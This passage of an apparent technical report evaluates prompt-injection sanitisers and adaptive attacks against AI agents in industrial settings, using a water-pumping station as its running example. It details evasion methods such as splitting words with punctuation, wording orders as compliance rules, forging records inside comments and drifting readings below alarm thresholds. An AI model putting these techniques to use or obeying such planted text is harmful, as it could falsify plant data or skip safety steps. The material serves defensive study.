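CommandSans is the best of the three because it is the only one that distinguishes commands by whom they are meant for. GPT-4's labelling instructions included a to-do list for a man named Bob, and the correct answer left its items unmarked. But a pump manual seldom names its reader, so "Close the valves" could be meant for anyone. The labelling instructions also told GPT-4 to pay special attention to short, bare commands near the end of a text, because a user's request to an assistant often looks like that. The last step of a procedure often does too, so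 line 8 is at more risk than the other lines.

The same leniency lets line 7 through. Under CommandSans's rule the line should stay, because it is an order to a technician in a document for technicians. The agent then copies it into the work order or changes the setpoint itself.

PISanitizer's behaviour is the hardest to predict. Its model is instructed to do anything the text says, and six of the eight lines are commands to somebody in the plant. The wording and position of each command would affect which one gets the most attention. The steps are short, so peaks in neighbouring lines could easily lie fewer than ten tokens apart, and PISanitizer would then group several steps and delete them together. It could also miss the planted command. Each head has a fixed total of attention to distribute, so in a text full of commands the planted one gets a smaller share, which could even drop below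 the 0.01 threshold.

SONAR's result is the clearest. Lines 2 to 8 are all instructions or commands, so they count as seeds regardless of what the operator asked. Even if the inference model missed one or two, the published algorithm deletes everything between the first seed and the last. This would stop both attacks, but the agent would also fail at the job, because it would learn that the seal lasts about 8,000 hours but not how to change it.

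A plant could switch off SONAR's rule for commands. Doing so barely changed the results in the AlpacaFarm tests, where attack success stayed at or below 2.4%. The remaining rules compare each sentence with the request. In a procedure, this comparison may do little to separate injected sentences from legitimate ones, because line 7 fits the request to write a work order about as well as line 5 does.

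### If a safety step disappears

SONAR's failure would at least be obvious. The agent would report that it had found no procedure, and the crew would open the manual. Losing a single line is much more dangerous, because the rest still looks like a complete procedure.

Suppose the cleaner removes line 2, so the work order begins with closing the valves. The crew arrives while the reservoir is full and the pump is idle, so nobody sees a reason to stop it. While a technician has a hand in the casing, the town's water use lowers the reservoir below the setpoint and the PLC starts the pump. Without line 4, the crew could open a casing that is still under pressure. An experienced technician would lock the switch and check the gauge without being told, but plants write these steps down because people sometimes forget them.

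CommandSans and PISanitizer delete tokens instead of whole sentences, so they can remove part of a line and reverse its meaning. If "Do not" disappears from line 4, the line becomes an instruction to open the casing. About a fifth of what PISanitizer deleted under attack was legitimate text, which suggests that this is a practical concern. An attacker could damage a procedure by putting a crude order right next to a safety step, so that the sanitiser deletes part of the step along with the order. With SONAR, two crude orders several lines apart might be enough to remove everything between them.

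Some of this is easy to fix. The sanitiser should leave a visible mark wherever it deletes something, and the agent program should not issue a procedure containing such a mark until a person has compared it with the original. Numbering the steps helps because ordinary code can check that none is missing, although it would not detect a lost "not". Geng and colleagues suggest a similar approach in which PISanitizer could flag instructions and a person or a fixed policy could then decide what to do with the sensitive ones.

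This would work well in a document with one suspicious line, but if PISanitizer marked every other step in a manual, people would soon approve the marks without looking, like the engineer in the WinCC demonstration who had clicked "always accept".

An attacker could also plant an instruction just to delay work. Delaying a seal change is a nuisance, but delaying an emergency shutdown procedure could be serious, so the crew should have copies of emergency shutdown procedures that do not pass through an agent.

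### Long manuals

A 200-page manual might contain 100,000 tokens. CommandSans processes text in windows of 512 tokens that overlap by half, so it would need about 400 windows. The model is small enough to handle that many, but it judges each window separately. If page 2 explains that the manual is for qualified technicians, the model can't use that information to help determine whom the instructions on page 140 are for.

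PISanitizer's limit of five deletions becomes a problem in a long document. The paper tests the tool on texts that contain one or a few planted passages and almost no other instructions. In a manual, five legitimate steps could use up all five deletions and leave the planted order in place. The plant could clean the manual section by section, but then each section could lose up to five groups of legitimate steps.

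SONAR compares each sentence with the average for the text, so longer texts produce more seeds. If the scores in a 4,000-sentence manual followed a bell curve, about one sentence in fifteen would score more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. That would give about 270 seeds before the rule for commands adds any, and the first and last would probably be near the beginning and end of the manual. SONAR would also have to work on one short section at a time.

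An agent rarely reads a whole manual. A search tool finds a few relevant passages, so the sanitiser has to clean only those. This keeps the cleaning fast, but the passages come without the chapter headings and warnings that surrounded them.

### Manuals in several languages

None of the three papers reports results in a language other than English. CommandSans has the best chance of working on a German or Spanish manual because it is based on XLM-RoBERTa, which was trained on text in about a hundred languages. But the examples used to train CommandSans itself come from overwhelmingly English collections. SONAR's inference model was trained on English sentence pairs, so a plant that uses another language would have to replace the model and test again.

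Grammar could also matter, because German and French manuals often give steps in the infinitive, roughly "to close the valve", where English uses a command. A model trained on English commands might miss a planted instruction in this form, or it might leave more of the legitimate steps in place, and only testing would show which.

Vendors often publish the same procedure in ten languages in one file. An attacker could put a malicious instruction in the Finnish section of a manual used at a plant in Portugal, where engineers are unlikely to read it but the agent's search tool might retrieve it. The plant should delete the languages it does not use before the agent gets the file, which doesn't require a language model.

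### Running the sanitiser on site

Many plants do not allow their control network to reach the internet, so a sanitiser has to run on their own hardware. CommandSans, PISanitizer and SONAR can all do this. CommandSans used GPT-4 only to label training texts, and the finished model works without it.

| | CommandSans | PISanitizer | SONAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the cleaning model | 279 million | 8 billion | 184 million |
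| Approximate memory for the model | 0.6 GB | 16 GB | 0.4 GB |
| Reported time per text | None | 1.8 s for thousands of tokens | 0.04 to 0.33 s for 2 to 10 sentences |
| Hardware in the tests | Not stated | H100 with 96 GB | RTX 5090 |

(The memory figures assume two bytes per parameter. One table in the CommandSans paper lists the larger edition of XLM-RoBERTa for the first version, which would need about twice as much.)

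CommandSans and SONAR would fit on an ordinary industrial computer, though they would probably run more slowly than on a graphics card. PISanitizer needs a server, and a processor like the one used in its tests can cost more than the pump. The difference in processing time would be large during a process upset. At the reported speeds, SONAR would take about 13 seconds to process 300 short alarm texts one after another. PISanitizer would take nine minutes for 300 long documents and less for alarms, but the paper gives no timing for short texts.

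Running the sanitiser locally keeps the plant's documents on site only if the agent's model also runs there. If the agent uses a model hosted by an outside provider, the cleaned manual goes to that provider, so the plant still needs a privacy filter.

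## Industrial documents with falsified content

A sanitiser that deletes instructions does not change the figures in a document. If an attacker changes the pressure limit in a pump's data sheet from 10 bar to 16 bar, the sheet contains no instruction to delete, and CommandSans and PISanitizer would most likely pass the false limit to the agent. Industrial companies have begun to use language models to turn one document into another, so a false figure can spread from a supplier's data sheet to a work order or a customs form. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, a Purdue University study, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) measured how often planted text corrupts this kind of work.

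### Six document tasks and five attack goals

The researchers gave five language models six tasks:

- Product data: convert a data sheet into a standard format for a digital product passport, which the EU will soon require for nearly all products.
- Chemical safety: summarise the hazards in a supplier's safety data sheet.
- Maintenance: write a work order from sensor logs and technicians' notes.
- Procurement: extract the terms of a vendor's quote.
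- Quality control: write an inspection report from an inspector's notes and a list of defect codes.
- Customs: extract tariff codes and restricted substances from a shipping manifest.

Some of these tasks need documents that companies do not publish, so each model wrote one sample document per task, and the researchers corrected the samples by hand. They inserted the attack text either at a random place in the source document or at the end of the prompt.

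Of 3,000 attacks, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. The choice of model affected the success rate most. Attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, 83.8% on Mistral-7B, 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet. The three most vulnerable models are small open models, the kind a plant could most easily run on its own hardware.

| Attacker's goal | Success, lowest to highest of the six tasks | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
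|---|---|---|---|
| Override: make the model follow a different instruction | 36% to 58% | 30% | 0% |
| Suppress: leave out information that belongs in the document | 27% to 78% | About 63% | 5% |
| Falsify: replace true information with false | 74% to 97% | 100% | 45% |
| Schema break: produce the wrong format | 61% to 71% | 46% | 1% |
| Exfiltrate: reveal information that should stay out | 61% to 71% | 40% | 2% |

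(The 63% is calculated from GPT-4o's average over the five goals.)

Falsification worked best on every task. Its highest rate, 97%, was on maintenance work orders, the task closest to what an agent at the pumping station would do. Suppression had its lowest rate, 27%, on work orders and its highest, 78%, on quality reports. Watson and colleagues suggest that missing information is more noticeable in some tasks than in others. That seems plausible, since a work order that lists no fault gives no reason for the work, while a quality report that omits a defect looks like any report on a sound part.

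Attacks in the source document succeeded 57.0% of the time, and those at the end of the prompt 73.2%. An attacker would normally have to control the software that builds the prompt to add text there, and a sanitiser that cleans documents would never receive that text, so 57.0% is the better estimate for planted documents. It may be too low for an agent, though. The researchers suspect that text near the end of the input has more influence, and an agent program appends each tool result to the end, so a manual the agent has just opened is already there.

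*From Regulation to Implementation* (2026), by the same team, suggests that malformed output would be an unreliable sign of attack, despite the low rates for schema breaks on Claude. With no attacker involved, five models wrote 400 files for a battery's product passport. Only 253 fitted the required format, and only 13 passed a stricter check for consistency between their parts. An alarm on malformed files would therefore often go off without an attack, and it would miss a false pressure limit written as a valid number.

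### How far to trust the figures

A program judged whether each attack succeeded by searching the output for markers, such as a phrase that the attack text had told the model to insert. This method can count a warning as a successful attack. In one procurement run, Claude reported that the document contained an instruction to change the quoted price to $0.01, and gave the true total of $11,040. A simple search for the false price would match that correct answer. Watson and colleagues give the details of the search only in their code, so some of Claude's 45% may be such warnings. In another run, Claude disclosed a confidential reference number by repeating it in the output while flagging it as suspicious.

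The researchers did not check whether the rest of each document was correct, with or without an attack. Their samples may also be tidier than real maintenance notes, which are full of abbreviations and contradictions.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of attack wordings and the model version tested. It describes three wordings for each attack, which would make 4,500 trials, but it reports 3,000, which fits two wordings. It also lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the models but reports results for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 4.6 is more likely because the team used it in an earlier study, but this doesn't settle the question. Until the researchers correct the discrepancy, the 10.7% figure is not a sound basis for choosing between versions. Anthropic has also since released Sonnet 5.5.

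Watson and colleagues did not test a sanitiser. How much one would have helped against falsification depends on the wording of the attacks, which the paper does not include. The paper's description of the attacks suggests that they were instructions. The researchers define every attack text as a malicious instruction, and they say falsification succeeded because the model was told that a value was wrong and needed changing. The false price in the procurement run was also an instruction.

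An attacker can falsely claim that a pump's pressure limit is 16 bar instead of 10 in several ways. CommandSans would probably delete an instruction telling the AI to report the limit as 16 bar. A correction notice stating that the 10 in the table is a misprint for 16 is harder to handle. Manufacturers do publish corrections, sometimes because the old figure was dangerous, so a sanitiser that deleted them all could leave the agent with the dangerous figure. If the attacker changes the number in the table itself, there is no added text for a sanitiser to delete.

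The Purdue rates therefore give little idea of how often a plain false figure would get through. The true rate could easily be higher, because a model asked to copy the pressure limit into a work order is following its instructions correctly when it copies 16. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a way to control how information flows through an agent, makes the same point about payments, noting that an agent can carry out exactly the steps the user wanted and still send the money to an account number the attacker supplied.

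### False records inside a comment

An attacker who can write only in a comment field may be able to make a false value look like official data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* tested comments and similar texts that imitate the format of the surrounding records. The model then mistakes part of the comment for a separate record from a trusted source. At the pumping station, a maintenance note could contain text that looks like a new reading from the level gauge.

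When GPT-5.2 was tested on an extended version of AgentDojo with no added defence, planted orders succeeded 0.2% of the time and forged records succeeded 49.1% of the time. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of 935 planted orders but none of the 108 forged records. Progress against planted orders is therefore poor evidence of progress against false content.

The researchers also added a random code, which an attacker could not guess, to the name of each genuine field. This reduced the success rate of forged records to 28.7%, with little loss of utility. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment in a total. Level readings are also a list, so an agent asked for the night's average might include a forged reading. A plant can prevent this by having ordinary software separate the numeric readings from the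 notes before the model receives either. That does not help if the attacker can write to the historian, because they can then add a false value directly to the numeric readings.

### Why the text cannot settle whether a statement is true

Suppose a maintenance note at a pumping station contains only the claim that the level gauge has read two metres too high since its replacement. The claim is true, and a technician wrote it. At a second, otherwise identical station, the gauge works correctly, and an attacker wrote the same note under the technician's name. The operator's request *T* and the text *C* are the same at both stations, so a sanitiser *s* returns the same output *s*(*T*, *C*). Keeping the note lets the attack through at the second station, but deleting it removes a warning at the first that the reservoir is only half as full as the gauge shows.

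A better language model cannot solve this problem, because the text does not show the difference between the two stations. The sanitiser needs further evidence *E*, such as a reading from another gauge, and a function *s*(*T*, *C*, *E*) that uses it, which means it checks facts as well as cleaning text.

A model can still check whether a claim is plausible. It might flag a claim that a new gauge in a five-metre reservoir is wrong by two metres. An attacker can instead claim an error of 30 centimetres, which is less suspicious but still enough to cause trouble if the agent keeps making the same correction.

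Removing the recommendation from a note may not remove its effect either. The forged note described earlier also recommended raising the setpoint by two metres. If a sanitiser deletes that recommendation but keeps the claim about the gauge, the agent can work it out for itself.

Neither correct formatting nor sensible wording proves that data is genuine. In *Silent Subversion* (2026), researchers placed a malicious component in a test satellite system. The component switched off the star tracker, which measures the satellite's orientation, and sent false readings with the same format, timing and identifiers. The radio forwarded them unchanged, and the ground software accepted them as genuine.

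### A second source that the attacker does not control

Watson and colleagues recommend comparing several sources before a figure enters a document. For the pressure limit, an engineer could check the vendor's data sheet against the plate on the pump. Checking it against the plant's equipment database may not reveal an error, because somebody may have filled in the database from the same data sheet.

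The level gauge poses the same problem. A second gauge is useful only if its reading reaches the agent by a route that bypasses the historian. An easy check is to compare what the PLC sent with what the historian stored. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends this for IT telemetry, where a mismatch between events sent and events received can reveal tampering. The check would expose a false value that exists only in the historian, but not a faulty or compromised gauge, because the PLC would have sent the same false value.

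If two sources disagree, the agent can tell that something is wrong but not which source is right. A third gauge allows a majority vote. Without one, the agent should leave the setpoint unchanged and tell the operator, who can send someone to look at the water.

Ordinary code should run the comparison so that the model doesn't decide whether it happens. In Qianxue Xia's grid simulation, Haiku twice skipped the independent meters when a note permitted it, whereas a fixed program would have read them anyway.

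A plant could also test how readily its agent accepts false data. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) introduces POTEMKIN, software that sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' replies. It supports MCP and requires no change to the agent's prompt. Its developers tested five general-purpose models with it, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, but an engineer could presumably place it in front of a simulated SCADA server and falsify one tag at a time.

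### What a signature on a document proves

A vendor can protect a manual with a digital signature. The vendor's software calculates a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes, and signs the hash with a secret key. The plant recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the vendor's public key. If an attacker has changed a pressure limit since the vendor signed the file, the check fails.

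A valid signature proves who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but the contents may still be false. The vendor may have made a typing error, or an attacker may have altered the draft before anyone signed it. A signed maintenance note proves even less, because someone with a contractor's stolen account may be able to sign false notes as that contractor.

Where data is signed also matters. In the satellite test, a signature added by the radio would have been valid on the false readings, because the malicious component sat between the genuine sensor and the radio. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which deals with corrupted training data, examines the attacks possible at each unsigned stage of a machine-learning pipeline and proposes hashes and signatures as protection. A manual also passes through several stages, in which software extracts the text from the PDF, divides it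 into passages and stores them in a search index. The agent reads these passages, not the signed file, so an attacker who can edit the index doesn't need to touch the manual. The plant should therefore hash the passages too, and check each one when the agent retrieves it.

Many old manuals have no signature, and some of their publishers no longer exist. A plant could have an engineer check the important figures against the equipment and then sign its own approved copy. That would be a lot of work for a whole library, but perhaps not for the limits and emergency procedures of a few dozen critical machines.

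### Checking readings against the laws of physics

Control engineers studied false data injection, an attack that uses false readings, long before anyone connected a language model to a plant. One defence uses process invariants, which *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) describes as relationships between measured values that must hold if the process obeys the laws of physics.

The pumping station has a simple one, because water cannot vanish. If the reservoir has an area *A*, the pump delivers a volume *V*ᵢₙ and the town uses a volume *V*ₒᵤₜ, the level should change by (*V*ᵢₙ − *V*ₒᵤₜ)/*A*. The difference between the reported change Δ*h* and this prediction is

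*r* = Δ*h* − (*V*ᵢₙ − *V*ₒᵤₜ)/*A*

A program raises an alarm when *r* is too far from zero. Suppose the area is 500 square metres and both flow meters record 600 cubic metres overnight, so the level should be the same in the morning. If an attacker makes the historian's reading drop from four metres to two, *r* is minus two metres, and 1,000 cubic metres of water appear to be missing.

If each flow meter can be wrong by 2%, their combined error can reach 24 cubic metres a night, or nearly five centimetres of level, so the alarm has to tolerate that much. An attacker could therefore lower the reading by four centimetres a night without triggering it, and after 50 nights the reading would be two metres too low. Totals for the whole period might not expose the attack either, because a constant error in both meters could account for up to 1,200 missing cubic metres.

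*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an agent that forecasts electricity demand and uses a language model to explain its state. In normal operation, the agent's forecasts were off by an average of 403 megawatts, so the researchers shifted the false demand readings by 600 megawatts. They judged that a much smaller shift would be indistinguishable from ordinary forecast error and that any simple threshold would catch a much larger one.

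Another invariant can catch the slow attack on the reservoir. The PLC runs the pump whenever the level is below the setpoint. If the historian shows 3.5 metres with the pump switched off, either the PLC has failed or one of the records is false. To avoid detection, the attacker would also have to falsify the pump's state and perhaps its flow. Each additional invariant makes it harder to falsify the records consistently, provided that some of the values come from a source the attacker cannot reach, such as the pump's electricity meter.

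*Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) reports that invariants immediately detected 10 of 18 attacks on a water-treatment system. Six of the eight missed attacks had not disturbed the process while the researchers were watching, so there was no physical anomaly to find. The other two were outside what the invariants could detect, one of them because no invariant covered the chemical properties of the water.

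An attacker with full knowledge of the process model, the control signals and the detection method can calculate false readings that satisfy every equation in the model, if they can change enough of the readings. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) reviews earlier detectors, including one whose designers assumed such an attacker.

The water balance would not expose the forged maintenance note. A gauge that always reads two metres too high still shows every rise and fall correctly, so *r* stays at zero whether the note is true or false. An engineer could test the note with the float switch near the rim, whose exact height is known, by raising the water slowly until the switch trips. If the gauge shows the switch's height at that moment, the note is false.

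## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

Most published success rates for sanitisers come from tests with fixed attacks, in which researchers write or collect a set of attack texts and count how many still work with the defence switched on. A real attacker whose text fails can change it and try again. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the text to defeat the particular defence in use. Defences usually do much worse against adaptive attacks, so a plant's operators should know how a sanitiser performs against them before relying on it to protect a setpoint.

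### What makes a test adaptive

In most adaptive attacks, the attacker tries several texts, scores how close each came to working, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. A person can do this by hand, or a program can use a language model to write the variations. How hard the test is for the defence depends mainly on what the researchers let the attacker know, see and try.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With full access, the attacker can read the model's internal values and calculate which changes of wording would help. With partial access, the attacker sees the probabilities of the model's possible outputs. With the least access, the attacker sees only the final output. Testers should also state whether the attacker knows which defence is running. Security researchers normally assume the attacker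 does, because a defence that relies on a secret design fails once someone buys a copy and studies it.

The number of attempts an attacker gets and the feedback from each one matter just as much. An attacker who can see which words a sanitiser deleted learns far more from a failed attempt than one who gets no feedback.

The test should also treat the sanitiser as a target. If researchers write an attack only to manipulate the agent's model, they are testing the sanitiser against an attacker who doesn't know it exists. An attacker who knows about the sanitiser could try to get text past it or make it delete legitimate text. If the sanitiser is a model that follows instructions, the attacker could also give it instructions.

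Papers report an attack's success either as the share of attempts that work or as the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works. These measures can give very different impressions of the same defence. For example, a defence could stop 99% of attempts and still fail at least once in every scenario.

### Twelve defences before and after adaptation

Earlier in 2025, Zhan and colleagues had tested eight defences for agents and reported that adaptive attacks broke them (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*). Nasr and colleagues then tested twelve defences, most of which had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

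Two of the twelve deal with jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The other ten deal with prompt injection: two add markings or reminders to the prompt, two train the model to resist, four detect injections, and two look for signs that the input has changed the model's behaviour. None of them is a sanitiser, so the results are only indirect evidence about sanitisation. They do show that a good score against fixed attacks can be poor evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who adapts.

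The researchers tested the detectors on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks. A language model wrote new attack texts after receiving earlier attempts, the agent's responses, a second model's scores and the detector's confidence score. It could make up to 800 attempts per scenario. The table compares the success of these attacks with that of AgentDojo's standard attack text. MELON, in the last row, is one of the two defences that look for changed behaviour.

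| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | Tasks Gemini solved, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Google's Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
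| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The GPT-5 Mini results are the clearest warning. The fixed attack never worked on this model, so a developer who tested only with that attack could have claimed a perfect score for any of these defences. Under adaptive attack, Prompt Guard 2 made no difference. PIGuard helped most, but with it Gemini solved only about half as many tasks. (With 80 scenarios, differences of a few points may be due to chance, including the apparent rise with ProtectAI's detector.)

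Many of the texts that got past the detectors resembled disguised advice, presenting the attacker's action as a routine step in the job the user had asked for. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector can't flag such texts without also flagging many harmless ones. They noticed no completely new kind of attack, so the program seems to have succeeded through repeated attempts. An attacker targeting a plant might need fewer attempts, because the disguised remedies in *LogJack* and the AIOpsShield study got past detectors without any adaptation.

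MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if both runs call the same tool. Keeping this design secret would have stopped about a fifth of the attacks against Llama 3.3 70B. The attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacking program did not know about MELON, and in 95% when it had the paper and the code.

Tests of DataSentinel, the other defence that looks for changed behaviour, suggest that developers' own results can be too optimistic. Its developers trained it against simulated adaptive attackers and reported almost no missed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case they tried. Their attacking program began with simple texts that failed, found a few that partly worked, and quickly refined those. Datta and colleagues, who developed SONAR, also report a 100% failure rate for DataSentinel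 in their own adaptive example.

### A competition with more than 500 attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants wrote attack texts for 40 AgentDojo challenges and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. According to the paper, participants beat every challenge.

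The people and the search program attacked 29 of the same scenarios. As a group, the people broke all of them, while the program broke 69%. Among the individuals who tried all 29, the best broke 75%. The group had a large advantage because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario, while the program had a single run.

The success rates per submission were much lower. With MELON, they ranged from 0.0% to 2.4% across models. However, these rates are a poor measure of a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with Prompt Guard 2. A detector is unlikely to make an agent easier to fool, so the difference probably reflects who took part and what they had already learned. Two GPT-5 settings with ProtectAI's detector also have a listed rate of 0.0%. Either successes there were too rare to show after rounding, or the claim that attackers succeeded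 at every challenge is slightly too strong.

### How hard the sanitisers' developers tried

The CommandSans, PISanitizer and SONAR papers each test a sanitiser against attackers who know about it, but the tests differ a great deal in strength.

| | CommandSans | PISanitizer | SONAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Human experts | The developers, with six attacks | The developers, with three attacks |
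| Access to the sanitiser | Source code and a view of the deleted text, but not the trained model | Full | Full |
| Size of the test | About 360 emails | 100 texts per attack | 208 texts per attack and style |
| Success without the sanitiser | 34% | 35% to 82% | Not listed |
| Success with the sanitiser | 2.8% | 0% to 4% | 0% to 2.4% |

CommandSans had the most realistic test, because people could change their attacks in response to what they saw. They attacked an agent that could read, search and send emails. Each attacker placed one email in the inbox, and the agent then received a fixed request to summarise certain messages. The attacker had to make the agent leak the summary or send a particular message to someone else. The screen showed which words CommandSans had deleted, and attackers could switch CommandSans off to practise.

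Das and colleagues report that attackers got past the defence in two ways: by breaking up words with punctuation, so that the labelling model did not recognise them, and by presenting the order as a compliance rule. Only one of 360 submissions succeeded by rewording, which the paper rounds up to 1%, although it is nearer 0.3%. The low rate is only partly reassuring, because an attacker who has found such a wording can use it again. In a plant, an order worded as a rule would also be hard to spot, because manuals are full of rules that don't say whom they address.

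The researchers then trained the extended version of CommandSans to handle broken-up words, and report an attack success rate of 1.7% for it. This result covers only fixed attacks, because nobody adapted the attack to the extended version. The published percentages match 122 successes out of 355 emails with no defence, 10 with the first version and 6 with the extended version, which suggests that the researchers used the same emails each time. The first version looks much weaker than its 2.8% rate implies if successes are counted by scenario, because the attackers achieved both of their goals against it.

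The PISanitizer test relied less on trial and error. Geng and colleagues wrote four attacks by hand and did not revise them when they failed. These attacks used tactics such as repeating the planted order or telling the cleaning model to ignore it. The other two attacks added a string of words and adjusted it over 500 rounds, using the model's internal values. Nasr and colleagues consider this technique unreliable for language models and recommend searching through ordinary text instead. Geng and colleagues found one of these two attacks hard to optimise because making the order persuasive conflicted with making it inconspicuous.

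The optimisation also had a slightly wrong target, because it lowered the average attention on the planted words, while PISanitizer uses the highest score in a group of words to decide what to delete. A single word above the limit could therefore cause PISanitizer to delete the whole group. An attacker who lowered the highest score instead might do better.

Another gap is that the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, did both the cleaning and the answering. An agent in a plant would probably use a much stronger model, which might understand text that the cleaning model can't. The puzzle that helped persuade GPT-5 to start the simulated pump may be an example. PISanitizer looks for words that its own model obeys, so text that model can't understand may receive little attention.

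The results partly support PISanitizer's central idea, that more effective attacks are easier to detect. Hiding from the sanitiser made three of the handwritten attacks less effective. Without a defence, they succeeded 35% to 40% of the time, compared with 66% for an ordinary attack on the same texts. PISanitizer also did far better than two rivals against an optimised attack that had not been adapted to any of the three defences. The attack succeeded at most 2% of the time against PISanitizer, 13% to 28% against DataFilter and 80% to 100% against PromptArmor.

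SONAR's test is more obviously incomplete, because the optimised attack disguised only one of the signals that SONAR combines, a sentence's contradiction of the user's request. An attacker who had read the paper would try to disguise the others too. The table of results also has no figures for an undefended model, so it is hard to tell how many of the disguised attacks would have worked without SONAR. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks might succeed.

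One of their attacks mixed fragments of the order with harmless sentences that supported the user's request. It succeeded less than 1% of the time, but the model's score on its real tasks fell to between 67% and 69%, compared with 82% to 89% under ordinary attacks. Datta and colleagues attribute the drop to the clutter in the text rather than to SONAR. Whatever the cause, it could help an attacker who only wants to keep an agent from using a shutdown procedure.

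None of these tests comes close to 800 attempts per scenario with feedback from the sanitiser after each one. PISanitizer's code is public, so other researchers could test it this way.

For AIOpsShield, where rewording achieves nothing, an adaptive test would instead have to search for fields that the defender forgot to list.

### What a sanitiser adds to a resistant model

A sanitiser has fewer attacks to stop when the agent's model already resists most planted instructions. In Das and colleagues' tests on InjecAgent, attacks succeeded 46.4% of the time on GPT-4 but only 3.5% of the time on the newer GPT-4o. CommandSans lowered the GPT-4o rate to 2.8%, and the extended version lowered it to 1.1%. But if a sanitiser deletes a safety step, the danger is the same however well the model resists attacks.

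A fair test therefore compares the same agent with and without the sanitiser, under attackers who adapt to each. An agent with a low attack success rate against fixed attacks may still benefit from a sanitiser, as GPT-5 Mini's jump from 0% to 75% shows. The public competition reported by He and Zharmagambetov is a better guide to a model's own resistance, because people could refine their attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding. Agents can also be attacked by other routes. *ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 96.7%, though its attacker is an authorised user who can also alter the tools' descriptions.

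### From one attempt to three hundred

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1% and the attacker makes 300 attempts, this comes to about 95%.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
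| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 78% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.8% | 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The 0.5% row corresponds to Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition, and the 2.8% row to CommandSans under human attack.

The formula also shows how small the published tests are. To keep the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts below 5%, a defence would have to keep *p* below about 0.017%, or one success in nearly 6,000 attempts. Researchers would need roughly 17,500 attempts with no successes to be reasonably confident of that. When PISanitizer stops all 100 attacks in a test, the result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of about 3%.

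Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on later attempts than the formula assumes. But resending the same failed text to the same model will often fail again, so those repeats help the attacker less than the formula assumes.

Attack success rates can also differ widely between plants even when the average is low. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time at one plant in ten and never at the other nine. The average is 1%, but an attacker who makes 300 attempts at a randomly chosen plant has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, because nine of the ten plants are immune.

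In the search attacks on GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard, half of the successful searches found a working text within 82 attempts. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 800 attempts would have broken nearly all of them, but 51% held. Some of these scenarios may be very hard to break, and some searches may have got stuck refining a poor idea. Nasr and colleagues think that restarting the search several times would break more scenarios.

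### How much of this applies to a plant

The pumping station gives an outsider very little feedback. Someone who types a sentence into the user name field sees only that the login failed. They can't see what the sanitiser deleted, what the agent wrote in its morning report or whether it considered changing the setpoint. They may not know there is an agent. The search program and the people in both human tests got far more feedback.

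The attacker also has fewer useful attempts. The station's agent reads the night's log once each morning, so 300 separate attempts would take about ten months. The attacker could put 300 different sentences into one night's log as user names, but the agent would then read them together, and that many strange names would be easy to notice.

Failed attempts leave evidence as well. Suppose that the operators notice each failed attempt with probability *d* and then shut the attacker out. The chance that the attacker succeeds first is

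*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With *p* at 1% and *d* at 10%, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being noticed is about 9%, even with unlimited attempts. If the operators notice only one failure in a hundred, it rises to about 50%. If a sanitiser deletes an attack without alerting the operator, the attacker can try again without risking detection. Alerts make every attempt risky, but only if false alarms are rare enough that the operator still reads the alerts.

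These advantages shrink if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Plants buy their SCADA software, agents and sanitisers from vendors, and an attacker may be able to buy the same products or rent the same model. On a private copy, the attacker can make thousands of attempts, see what the sanitiser deletes each time and leave no trace at the plant. They then need to insert only the text that worked best. The relevant figure becomes the chance that a rehearsed attack also works at the real site, rather than the success rate of an average attempt.

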